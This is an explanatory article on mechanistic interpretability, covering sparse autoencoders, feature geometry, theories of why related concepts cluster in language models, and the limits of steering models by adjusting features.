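# How large language models group concepts internally, and whether knowing this lets people control them

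## What it means for a model to group concepts, and what control would require

Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which they learn to do from very large collections of writing. Their designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so the finished program is a large set of numbers with no record of what they mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers do. Its researchers have found patterns inside models that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a city, a mood or an error in computer code. The patterns for related concepts tend to resemble one another.

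Some of these researchers expect this knowledge to let people control models precisely, by turning a chosen concept up or down. Others are more doubtful. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey on whether understanding models makes them safer, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers can find a mechanism and confirm it by experiment without gaining reliable control of the behaviour it produces.

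### From a word to a prediction

Take the sentence "She repaid her loan to the bank". The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a component called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's vector on its own. Both components add their results to the vector instead of replacing it:

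vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running total is called the residual stream, and its values for one token at one layer are that token's activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the final token is "bank", a full stop might receive a high probability and "giraffe" a very low one. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

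Attention lets a model use a word's context. The word "bank" starts from the same vector in "She repaid her loan to the bank" and "She rowed her boat to the bank", but later layers add information about a loan in one sentence and a boat in the other. Only earlier words can contribute this information. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". At the word "bar", the model cannot yet distinguish the two meanings, because the words that would distinguish them come later.

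A data point in this research is the vector that one layer produces for one token, given everything before it. A sentence of seven tokens yields seven data points at each layer, and the same word can yield very different vectors depending on the text before it.

### Two senses of grouping

A feature is a pattern in activations that corresponds to a concept or a property of the text. The pattern is usually a direction, meaning a fixed set of proportions among the numbers in an activation. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts are directions, that they combine by addition, and that length along a direction gives a concept's intensity. An activation would then be a sum of concepts in different amounts, such as some "finance" plus some "past tense". Superposition is the related idea that a model stores more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions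 overlap.

Researchers disagree about what should count as a "feature". Barez and colleagues reserve the word for structures that both predict a concept and affect what the model does with it. Others use it for any direction or subspace, whether or not it affects anything. The looser definition is safer for judging claims about control, because researchers must then test whether a feature has an effect instead of assuming it by definition.

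In one sense, a model groups concepts when many different contexts activate the same feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes a feature that is active on a misspelled variable name in Python, similar bugs in two other programming languages, and a division by zero. These contexts share few words, but each contains an error in code. The feature is not active on typing errors in ordinary English.

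People can also mean that many features lie near each other. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Templeton and colleagues found that features for vaccines, particular diseases and organs involved in immune response lay near a feature for immunology. A feature for legal immunity was in the same neighbourhood but well apart from the medical ones.

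Researchers find a model's concept groups after training, by collecting activations, extracting features and measuring the angles between them. The model runs no clustering algorithm, and training adjusts its parameters to predict text better without sorting concepts into named sets. Researchers also supply the names, typically by having a person or another LLM read the passages on which a feature is most active and write a short label, so a label can be wrong even when the feature is real.

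### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The best-known tool for extracting features without deciding in advance what to look for is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is a small network, separate from the language model, that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features chosen out of a large set. The full set is its dictionary. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, an encoder first computes a reading for each feature i from an activation x:

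fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The weights wᵢ and the bias bᵢ are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its reading, plus a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training makes the following loss as small as possible, on average over a large body of text:

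loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term measures how much the rebuilt activation differs from the original. The right-hand term penalizes every reading above zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once, and each one would probably mean little on its own.

As a toy example, suppose activations have only three numbers, the dictionary has four features, and "bank" in the sentence about the loan has the activation x = (2, 0.1, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, let each wᵢ equal dᵢ and let c be zero.

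| Feature | Direction dᵢ | Bias bᵢ | dᵢ · x | Reading fᵢ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| finance | (1, 0, 0) | −0.2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| rivers | (0, 1, 0) | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| past tense | (0, 0, 1) | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| boats | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | −1.5 | 1.28 | 0 |

Two of the four features are active. The decoder returns 1.8 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.8, 0, 0.8), which differs from the original by (0.2, 0.1, 0.2). The squared error is 0.09. With λ at 0.1, the penalty on the readings is 0.1 × (1.8 + 0.8) = 0.26, so the loss is 0.09 + 0.26 = 0.35.

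The readings are a little low, at 1.8 where the activation holds 2. Real autoencoders of this type have the same fault, called shrinkage, because the loss penalizes larger readings. A newer design, which Jørgensen and Hansen use, penalizes the number of active features instead of their size, and leaves readings above a threshold unchanged.

The directions in the table also show what overlap means. "Rivers" and "boats" are related concepts, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. "Finance" and "boats" are unrelated but still have a similarity of 0.6, because four directions cannot all be perpendicular in three dimensions. Real activations have far more dimensions, but dictionaries also have far more features to fit into them. The largest of Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the activations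 rebuilt from them captured at least 65% of the variation in the originals, leaving up to 35% that the features did not capture.

### How steering works

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its output. The basic formula is short:

new activation = old activation + strength × concept vector

The concept vector can be a feature direction from a dictionary, or it can come from labelled examples. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) use labelled examples in *Aggregate and conquer*. They train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from activations, at each layer of the model. They then extract the direction that matters most to each probe's decisions and add it to every token's activation at that layer. In MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan,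 one of the researchers, compares searching a dictionary to fishing with a big net, and starting from labelled examples to choosing bait for one species. Starting from labelled examples has the drawback that somebody has to think of the concept first.

In the toy, steering "bank" towards boats with a strength of 2 gives

(2, 0.1, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.2, 1.7, 1)

Running the encoder again gives a reading of 1.78 for "boats", up from 0, as intended. "Rivers" rises from 0 to 1.5, which may be tolerable for a neighbouring concept. "Finance" also rises, unintentionally, from 1.8 to 3.0, and is still the strongest reading of the four. "Past tense" does not change. This unwanted effect of one feature on the reading of another is called interference, and it follows from the angles between the features alone.

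Templeton and colleagues use a variant called clamping. They split the activation into the part the autoencoder rebuilds and the error it leaves, set one feature's reading to a chosen value, and add the error back. In the toy example, clamping "boats" to 2 turns the rebuilt part into (3.0, 1.6, 0.8), and adding the error back gives (3.2, 1.7, 1) again. Clamping is the same addition, with a strength equal to the chosen value minus the current reading. Setting the reading to zero, which researchers call ablation, removes the feature.

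The later layers still compute with the altered activation, so this arithmetic doesn't determine what the model writes. Only running those layers shows the effect on the text.

### The claim and its five links

When Anthropic announced the Claude 3 Sonnet results in 2024, it reported that changing features changed the model's responses, and argued from this that the features "causally shape" the model's behaviour as well as accompany it. Its main example was a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The company suggested that the same techniques might one day help to monitor AI systems for deception, steer them towards better outcomes or remove dangerous subject matter. It also conceded that it had found only a small part of the model's concepts and had yet to show that the features could improve safety.

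A February 2026 paper in *Science*, from the same group as *Aggregate and conquer*, steered open models with 512 concepts. The researchers argued more broadly that "understanding internal representations could lead to fundamental performance and safety improvements", according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*. Mikhail Belkin, who led the work with Radhakrishnan, had said of an earlier version, in UC San Diego's *Steering AI*, that a deeper view of the model's internal process lets researchers predict and influence its outputs.

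Controlling a model by knowing how it groups concepts depends on several claims being true. The map of concepts has to reflect the model, and the features on it have to cause behaviour. Changing a feature has to have the intended effect and few others. The method also has to work better than simpler ones and keep working in real use. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next.

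A dictionary can rebuild activations well but divide them up differently from how the model does. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that many different dictionaries can reach a similar loss, so a low loss does not show which one matches the model's own grouping. In the toy example, we can replace "finance" and "past tense" with a single feature for "finance in the past tense", pointing along (0.89, 0, 0.45). With a reading of 2.24, it rebuilds the same activation almost exactly, and the loss falls from 0.35 to about 0.23, even though the model is unchanged. Probes have a related weakness, because a classifier can pick up information that the model's later layers never use.

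To show that a feature causes behaviour, researchers have to intervene on it. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could respond reliably to some kind of text and yet have no function. Joshi and colleagues distinguish kinds of evidence by the claims they support, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. If activations predict refusal, refusal can be decoded from them. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows whether the model would have refused a particular harmful prompt it complied with if its activations had been different.

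A successful intervention is also only limited evidence of how a model groups concepts. A vector that reliably changes the output gives people some control, but it may mix several concepts or work through a process the model doesn't normally use. People could therefore have some control without much understanding, or the reverse. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They attributed this to unsettled vocabulary in a young field, not to unreliable findings.

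Control requires precision as well as an effect. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling LLMs, treats control as shifting the output in a desired direction while leaving the behaviour that matters to the task unchanged. A model made to mention boats in every sentence would show a strong effect but couldn't usefully answer a question about a loan. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) measures both how often raising a feature puts its concept into the text and how much coherence the text loses, meaning its grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt.

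These two measures trade off against each other as the strength setting changes. Templeton and colleagues usually had to push a feature beyond its natural range to get an interesting result, but when they set it to around 100 times its observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated. They suspect they had to push so far because they changed one feature at a time, whereas several related features would be active together in ordinary text. If they are right, how a model groups concepts matters directly for control, because changing one feature alone would be an unnatural way to express a concept.

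Asking a model for what one wants is simpler than intervening on its features. Bhalla and colleagues found that such interventions often damaged coherence and did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend sparse autoencoders, steered models much better with them by using labelled data to select features, but still fell slightly short of prompting. They add that the comparison can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a reasonable defence of the autoencoder as a scientific instrument, but it matters less to somebody who only wants to change the output. Radhakrishnan maintains that steering can bring out concepts in ways that prompting cannot. If so, a fair test has to include such cases.

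In real use, a control method has to handle prompts that nobody tried in the laboratory, long conversations, and users who want it to fail. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the effects of steering depend heavily on the layer, the strength, the prompts and the model, and argues that an intervention meant for safety must be "robust, specific, and mechanistically understood". Barez and colleagues caution that what steers one model on one task may not carry over to another. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which the makers of closed commercial models do not give to outsiders, so the group that published in Science could not test its method on models such as Claude.

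## Theories of why related concepts end up close together

Templeton and colleagues found a cluster of immunology features in Claude 3 Sonnet. This was hard to reconcile with the best-known theory of superposition, which implied that features should spread apart. Newer theories explain such clusters by the models' training text, where some words appear together far more often than others.

### Overlap as noise

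A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but if small overlaps are acceptable, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. These overlaps make features interfere with each other.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this trade-off by training very small networks on artificial data. Each network received a list of feature values x, squeezed it into a shorter vector h, and tried to rebuild the list:

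h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction for feature i, and b is a list of biases. The researchers varied how often the features were zero, because most features of real text are absent most of the time.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how rare the features were. When all five were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

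The reason is easiest to see in a network without the ReLU, where training reduces a loss of roughly this form:

loss ≈ Σ Iᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the right-hand sum runs over all pairs of different features. The left-hand sum shrinks when a feature gets a direction of full length, while the right-hand sum penalizes every overlap. Adding the ReLU makes negative overlaps harmless as long as only one feature is active, because it turns the resulting negative readings into zero, and this is why opposite pairs appear. When all features matter equally, the task resembles the Thomson problem of finding how mutually repelling electrons settle on a sphere.

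This formula doesn't depend on which features occur together, so it doesn't explain why a feature for vaccines would lie nearer to immunology than to medieval architecture. Elhage and colleagues warned that the shapes they found might be partly specific to their toy networks. They also tried features that were correlated in pairs, but their data lacked the broad shared patterns of real text, where a single topic makes hundreds of words more likely at once.

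### Why overlap helps when words appear together

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of network but replaced the artificial data with Wikipedia text. The researchers took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and cut the text into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs. The input for each block was a list of 10,000 ones and zeros recording which words were present, called a bag of words because it ignores their order. The words were the features, so the researchers knew what the features were, which nobody does for a large language model.

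The network's reading for word i is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, and the sum runs over all the other words j. The ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ part is the word's own signal, and the sum is the interference. Elhage and colleagues treated interference as noise to keep small or filter out. But if word j usually appears alongside word i, its contribution tends to arrive just when the reading for word i ought to be high.

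A small example shows when this helps. Suppose 100 passages include six that contain both "December" and "Christmas", three that contain only "December", and one that contains only "Christmas". The network has a single dimension for the two words, so each direction is a number, and the biases are zero. The table gives the total squared error for three layouts. The last column is for a different set of passages, in which each word is as frequent as before but the two never appear together.

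| Layout | December, Christmas | Error if the words often meet | Error if they never meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| December only | 1, 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Opposite | 1, −1 | 12 | 0 |
| Overlapping | 0.71, 0.71 | 2 | 8 |

In the overlapping layout, both ‖wᵢ‖² and wᵢ · wⱼ are 0.5. A passage with both words gives "Christmas" a reading of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is correct, and half of it comes from "December". The opposite layout fails on this passage because the two words cancel out, but it makes no errors if the words never appear together. The older theory is therefore right about features that rarely occur together but wrong about features that often do.

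Overlap also means that a passage with only "December" gives "Christmas" a false reading of 0.5. A bias of −0.4 would cut this to 0.1 but would also cut the correct reading from 1 to 0.6. The trained network showed a similar tradeoff. It rebuilt "Christmas" at just 0.2 when that was the only word in the input. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Christmas", the other words brought the reading closer to 1. When related words appeared without "Christmas", the bias and the ReLU suppressed most of the false signal.

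Sharing directions also allows smaller weights. To filter out interference, the network needs a direction of roughly full length for every word, so the squared lengths add up to about the number of words. If the network instead relies on patterns that many words share, the squared lengths add up to about the number of dimensions, which is far smaller. Developers often train models with weight decay, which keeps pushing weights towards zero and so favors sharing.

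The experiments matched this reasoning. With 200 dimensions for the 10,000 words, Prieto and colleagues saw clear clusters, such as sports, verbs and proper names. A cluster of scientific words contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters faded with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. They judged this from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances, but two other plotting methods also showed clusters. Clusters also appeared in a small transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, although its task was to list the words it had already seen, not to predict the next one.

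Many words still needed filtering. In one network with 800 dimensions, a decoder without a ReLU could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, but 4,073 others needed the ReLU. Even words that the network reconstructed poorly fell into sensible clusters. Sensible clusters therefore don't guarantee that the network stores much about each word.

### Why the months form a circle

The bag-of-words network also arranged the months in a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" beside the months they usually accompany. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out why this happens. They began with word2vec, an older kind of program that gives each word one fixed vector, whatever the sentence. It learns only from co-occurrence, meaning how often two words appear near each other. The relevant statistic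 for words i and j is

M(i, j) = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words close together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of finding each word at all. M is zero if the words appear close together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they do so more often.

Earlier work had shown that word2vec in effect breaks the table M into its eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by M, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each eigenvector gives every word one coordinate, scaled by the square root of the eigenvalue. Word vectors with d dimensions use the eigenvectors with the d largest eigenvalues.

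For the months, the table has a simple symmetry. January and February appear together about as often as November and December do, because what matters is the gap and not the position in the year. Number the months from 0 to 11 and let C(r) be the entry for two months that are r apart. Now try a pattern that rises and falls once a year, with the value cos(30° × j) for month j. Multiplying the table by this pattern gives, for month i,

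Σ C(r) cos(30°(i + r)) = cos(30°i) Σ C(r) cos(30°r) − sin(30°i) Σ C(r) sin(30°r)

The sum with the sines is zero, because r months forwards and r months backwards have the same C and opposite sines. What remains is the original pattern multiplied by λ₁ = Σ C(r) cos(30°r), so the pattern is an eigenvector. The matching sine pattern is one too, with the same eigenvalue. After scaling both patterns to length 1, month i has the coordinates

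√(λ₁/6) × (cos 30°i, sin 30°i)

These are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle, with December next to January. The same argument applies to patterns that repeat n times a year, with λₙ = Σ C(r) cos(30°nr). For n = 2, the months go twice around a second circle, in two other dimensions.

The sizes of the circles depend on how quickly co-occurrence falls as the gap grows. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decline fits the months well. Suppose, for illustration, that co-occurrence falls by a factor of e, or about 2.7, for every three months. Each extra month then multiplies it by q = 0.717. Two months are also linked by longer routes around the calendar, such as January to the April of the following year, and adding up all of these gives

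λₙ = (1 − q²) / (1 − 2q cos(30°n) + q²)

λ₁ is 0.487/0.272 = 1.79 and λ₂ is 0.487/0.797 = 0.61. The radii are √(1.79/6) = 0.55 for the yearly circle and √(0.61/6) = 0.32 for the half-yearly one. A flat plot of the two largest components shows only the yearly circle. In three dimensions, the half-yearly circle bends the yearly one into a saddle.

Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. Its components are still sines and cosines, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles. The slowest ones put the years in order, and the faster ones add ripples. These shapes appear in word vectors from Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The Wikipedia curve has kinks at the two world wars because the amount of writing about those years breaks the symmetry. For both months and years, the theory usually predicts the components' relative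 sizes well but not their absolute sizes, because real statistics violate one of its simplifying assumptions.

### What happens without the month pairs

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on pairs of months, and found that the months still formed a circle in the right order without the statistics for those pairs. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months appear together, but they edited the table of statistics rather than retraining a language model on altered text. They set every month–month entry to the value for unrelated words, then recomputed the word vectors with 1,000 dimensions and a vocabulary of 25,000 words.

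The rest of the vocabulary explains this. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Such words carry enough information about the seasons to recover the months' positions. The circle still appeared when the researchers kept only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, but the months came out in the wrong order when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen". A word's position therefore depends on many other words, and editing a few entries in a very large table barely changes the table's main components.

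Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the argument from circles to symmetries of any kind. They proved that if an operation leaves the co-occurrence statistics unchanged, the symmetry determines which shapes the word vectors can form, while the prominence of each shape depends on the text. For the months, the operation is a shift along the calendar, and the resulting shapes are again circles.

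Their new example was the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The operations are transposition, which moves a chord up or down in pitch, and inversion, which turns it upside down and swaps major with minor. A table that obeyed both symmetries exactly would capture about 82% of the variation in the real one. The predicted shape was two interleaved rings, one for major chords and one for minor, in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. The real chord vectors matched it with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

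Storan and colleagues also studied stars and constellations, where the symmetry is rotation of the sky. Other researchers had found that LLMs arrange these objects on a sphere. The theory predicted finer patterns on top of the sphere, and these appeared in five of the seven models. The evidence that text produces this arrangement is weaker. It comes from four astronomy books, which the researchers chose from 24 because their word statistics already correlated with positions in the sky. The similarity to the true sphere was 0.55 for the books, against 0.92 for the language model Mistral Large 2. Simulations suggested that the small amount of text could account for the difference. The researchers acknowledge that many families of words will have no such symmetry.

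### Geometry as a by-product or a tool

In these theories, a model inherits the shapes from its text, but the shapes might also be useful to the model. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, describe a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as hues on a colour wheel. A manifold is the curved arrangement of those values inside the model. They proved that if the cosine similarity between nearby points depends only on how far apart the values are, then length along the curve is proportional to the distance between the values. For twentieth-century years in OpenAI's early model GPT-2 small, the order along the curve matched the calendar almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

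Modell and colleagues also suggest why such curves bend through more dimensions than seem necessary. Each layer first takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives. A weighted sum can recover the year from a simple arc, but if the curve winds through extra dimensions, weighted sums can also recover more complicated functions of the year, such as its square. On this view, the ripples are useful to later layers regardless of what produced them.

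Co-occurrence cannot explain every shape. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to tell in which direction one US city lies from another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were linked more often than others, but the network still arranged them as a map. It needed this map to do its task. When the researchers kept only the internal directions that carried the coordinates, accuracy was 93%, compared with 98% for the full network. When they removed those directions, it fell to 22%. By contrast, shared statistics are enough to produce the month circle in their bag-of-words experiment, though it may look similar on a plot.

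Researchers have the same disagreement about hierarchies, such as the one in which a bird is an animal and an animal is an organism. Kiho Park and colleagues proposed that the vector for a specific concept is the vector for the general concept plus a perpendicular one. In two dimensions, "animal" could be (1, 0), "bird" (1, 0.5) and "fish" (1, −0.5). All three have the same value along the "animal" direction, so adding (0, −1) turns "bird" into "fish" without changing how strongly the activation represents an animal. Park and colleagues argued for this layout on the grounds that a concept vector should raise the probability of its own concept without affecting unrelated ones.

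In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) obtained nearly the same geometry without assuming that it serves any purpose. They started from WordNet, a database that links words to more general ones, and found that words appear together less often the more links separate them. For organisms, their fitted curve gives M as 1.967 for a word with itself, 0.166 for "bird" and "fish" (two links apart, through "animal"), and 0.014 for "bird" and "flower" (four links apart).

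The splits in the hierarchy follow from these numbers. With only the words "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", a pattern that is positive for the plants and negative for the animals has an eigenvalue of 1.967 + 0.166 − 2 × 0.014 = 2.11. A pattern that separates only "bird" from "fish" has an eigenvalue of 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80. The broad division has the larger eigenvalue, so it comes first, and finer ones follow. Nava and Wyart found this order in word2vec vectors and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens.

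They also repeated Park and colleagues' check, which measures the angle between a general concept and the refinement that leads to a more specific one. The angle was close to 90° in Gemma, and also in vectors computed from the fitted co-occurrence curve alone. Perpendicular refinements are therefore not enough to show that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart also conclude that function does not drive this organization, although function may benefit from it. Their evidence does not establish this for language models, because their derivation covers word2vec and the Gemma results show a match without showing what caused it.

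*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) summarizes another line of theory, about categories at the same level. In their last layer, networks that sort inputs into classes tend to place the classes at the corners of a simplex, a shape such as a triangle or tetrahedron whose corners can all be equally far apart. Later researchers found a similar structure by treating next-token prediction as a kind of classification. The task of telling outputs apart produces this geometry and keeps categories distinct, whereas shared context pulls related words together.

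### What the theories suggest about steering

If related concepts overlap because this helps prediction, changing one may also change its neighbours. In the example with a single dimension, adding the "December" direction to an activation raises the readings for "December" and "Christmas" equally, because no other dimension distinguishes the two words. The month circles are a less extreme case. With the two radii worked out above, pushing an activation towards January raises the readings for December and February by 77% as much as the reading for January, and lowers the reading for July by about half as much as January's rises.

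In ordinary text this overlap is mostly helpful, since a passage that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas. But if somebody adds the "December" vector while a model is writing about tax law, the overlap also adds a signal for Christmas that nothing in the text supports. This is an inference from the geometry, and neither Prieto and colleagues nor Karkada and colleagues tested it by steering a language model. Later layers might filter out the unwanted signal, as the ReLU and the bias partly did in the bag-of-words network.

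The choice of vector could also matter. In the layout that Park and colleagues proposed, adding the whole "bird" vector also raises "animal", while adding the difference between "fish" and "bird" does not change it. The difference between two closely related concepts might therefore allow more precise control than either concept's own vector. Even a difference can fail when the concepts lie on a curve. If the months form a circle, a straight line from January to July passes through the centre, where an activation is equally close to all twelve months. The edited statistics also suggest that developers would struggle to remove a concept by deleting the sentences that mention it, because other words could preserve its position. That too would need a test on a model trained from scratch.

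These theories rest mainly on pairwise statistics for single words, each with one fixed vector, whereas a language model computes a new activation for every context. For example, "May" sits off the circle of months in word2vec because it is also a verb. In Gemma 2 2B, it sits off the circle when it appears alone, but moves towards its proper place over successive layers if the prompt begins "The month of the year is". Karkada and colleagues say their theory does not yet explain this. The concepts that matter most for safety, such as deception or the refusal of a harmful request, correspond even less closely to a single word whose neighbouring words can be counted.

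## Maps of the concepts found inside models

People write about inner conflict in many different words, so word counts alone can't identify it. A sparse autoencoder can pick out such a concept as a feature in a model's activations, and researchers can then see which other features lie near it. The resulting maps mostly confirm that related concepts lie close together, though what counts as one concept depends partly on how the researcher draws the map.

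### Neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained their three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract concepts. They mapped the area around a feature by finding the features with the highest cosine similarity to it.

The nearest neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature included features for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County were further away, and those for tourist attractions abroad, such as Scotland's Isle of Skye and France's Médoc wine region, were further still. Alcatraz is physically close to the bridge, whereas Skye is related to it only because tourists visit both. Cosine similarity reduces both kinds of relation to one number, so somebody has to read the features to learn why they are neighbours.

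The features near "inner conflict" did not form clean clusters. Features about balancing trade-offs lay near features about opposing principles and legal conflict, while features about emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt lay in a different area. The map has no clear boundary around inner conflict, so a developer who wanted a model to show less of it would have to decide whether that includes weighing trade-offs.

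The size of the dictionary also changes the map. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each close to the original feature but more specific. Researchers call this feature splitting. With more features available, an autoencoder can give a common combination its own feature, such as "finance in the past tense" in the toy example. The number of San Francisco features therefore depends as much on the dictionary as on the model. The larger dictionaries also had some features with no counterpart in the smallest, such as a group about earthquakes.

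Even the largest dictionary had gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Many features were also "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
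| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The number of live features roughly determines how rare a concept can be and still get its own feature. The researchers checked this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary with N live features was more likely than not to include a concept if it came up more than about once per N tokens. For the largest dictionary, that threshold was about one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

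A model may represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But someone who wanted to strengthen or weaken the concept of New York City would then have no single feature to adjust.

### Features that are active in the same documents

Those neighbourhoods come from a few features that the researchers chose and inspected. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) uses statistics to test whether, across a whole dictionary of features, those that tend to be active in the same documents also point in similar directions.

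The researchers used Gemma 2 2B and a dictionary of about 16,000 features for its layer 12. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and split them into blocks of 256 tokens, with at most four blocks per document. A feature counted as active if its reading was above 1. Two features counted as co-occurring if both were active in the same block, even on different tokens. With blocks this long, co-occurrence reflects a shared subject more than a shared phrase.

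Common features co-occur often just because they are common, so the researchers converted the counts into scores that allow for this. They tried five formulas, and the one that matched the geometry best was the phi coefficient:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a is the number of blocks with both features, b and c are the numbers with only the first or only the second, and d is the number with neither. Suppose there are 1,000 blocks and each feature is active in 100. If the features are unrelated, they should share about 10 blocks, which gives a φ of 0. If they share 60, φ is 0.56. A simpler formula, the fraction of blocks where the features are both active or both inactive, gives 0.82 and 0.92 for the same cases. These values are close because most of the agreement comes from blocks where neither feature is active.

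An algorithm then sorted the features into groups using only these scores, not the features' directions. With two groups, one was active mainly on computer code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat logs and parliamentary debates, and one mainly for scientific papers. The code-and-mathematics group appeared with all five formulas.

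To compare these groups with the geometry, Li and colleagues sorted the features again using only cosine similarity. They measured the agreement between the two sortings with adjusted mutual information, a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. They then shuffled the labels of the geometric groups to see how much agreement chance would produce. The real agreement was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled result.

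They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's co-occurrence group from its direction, and tested it on the 20% of features they had held back. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations higher than when they replaced the real directions with random ones.

These tests rule out chance as the reason that features active in the same documents point in similar directions. They don't show that the match is close, because with 16,000 features even a weak tendency can be many standard deviations from chance. A coin that lands heads in 55% of 16,000 tosses is more than 12 standard deviations from fair, but someone who always bets on heads still loses 45% of the time. The tests also don't identify a cause, and the topics of the training text could produce both the shared activity and the similar directions. The groups are also very broad. The two-group version divides the dictionary roughly in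 half, so turning "code and mathematics" up or down would affect thousands of features.

Li and colleagues also looked at the shape of the whole cloud of features. Its variation falls off steadily from the widest direction to the narrowest, whereas an evenly spread cloud would be about equally wide in every direction. The drop is steepest in the middle layers. Their fitted slope for layer 12 implies that the 100th widest direction has about 11% as much variation as the widest, compared with 33% at the first layer they measured. They suggest that middle layers may compress information into fewer dimensions.

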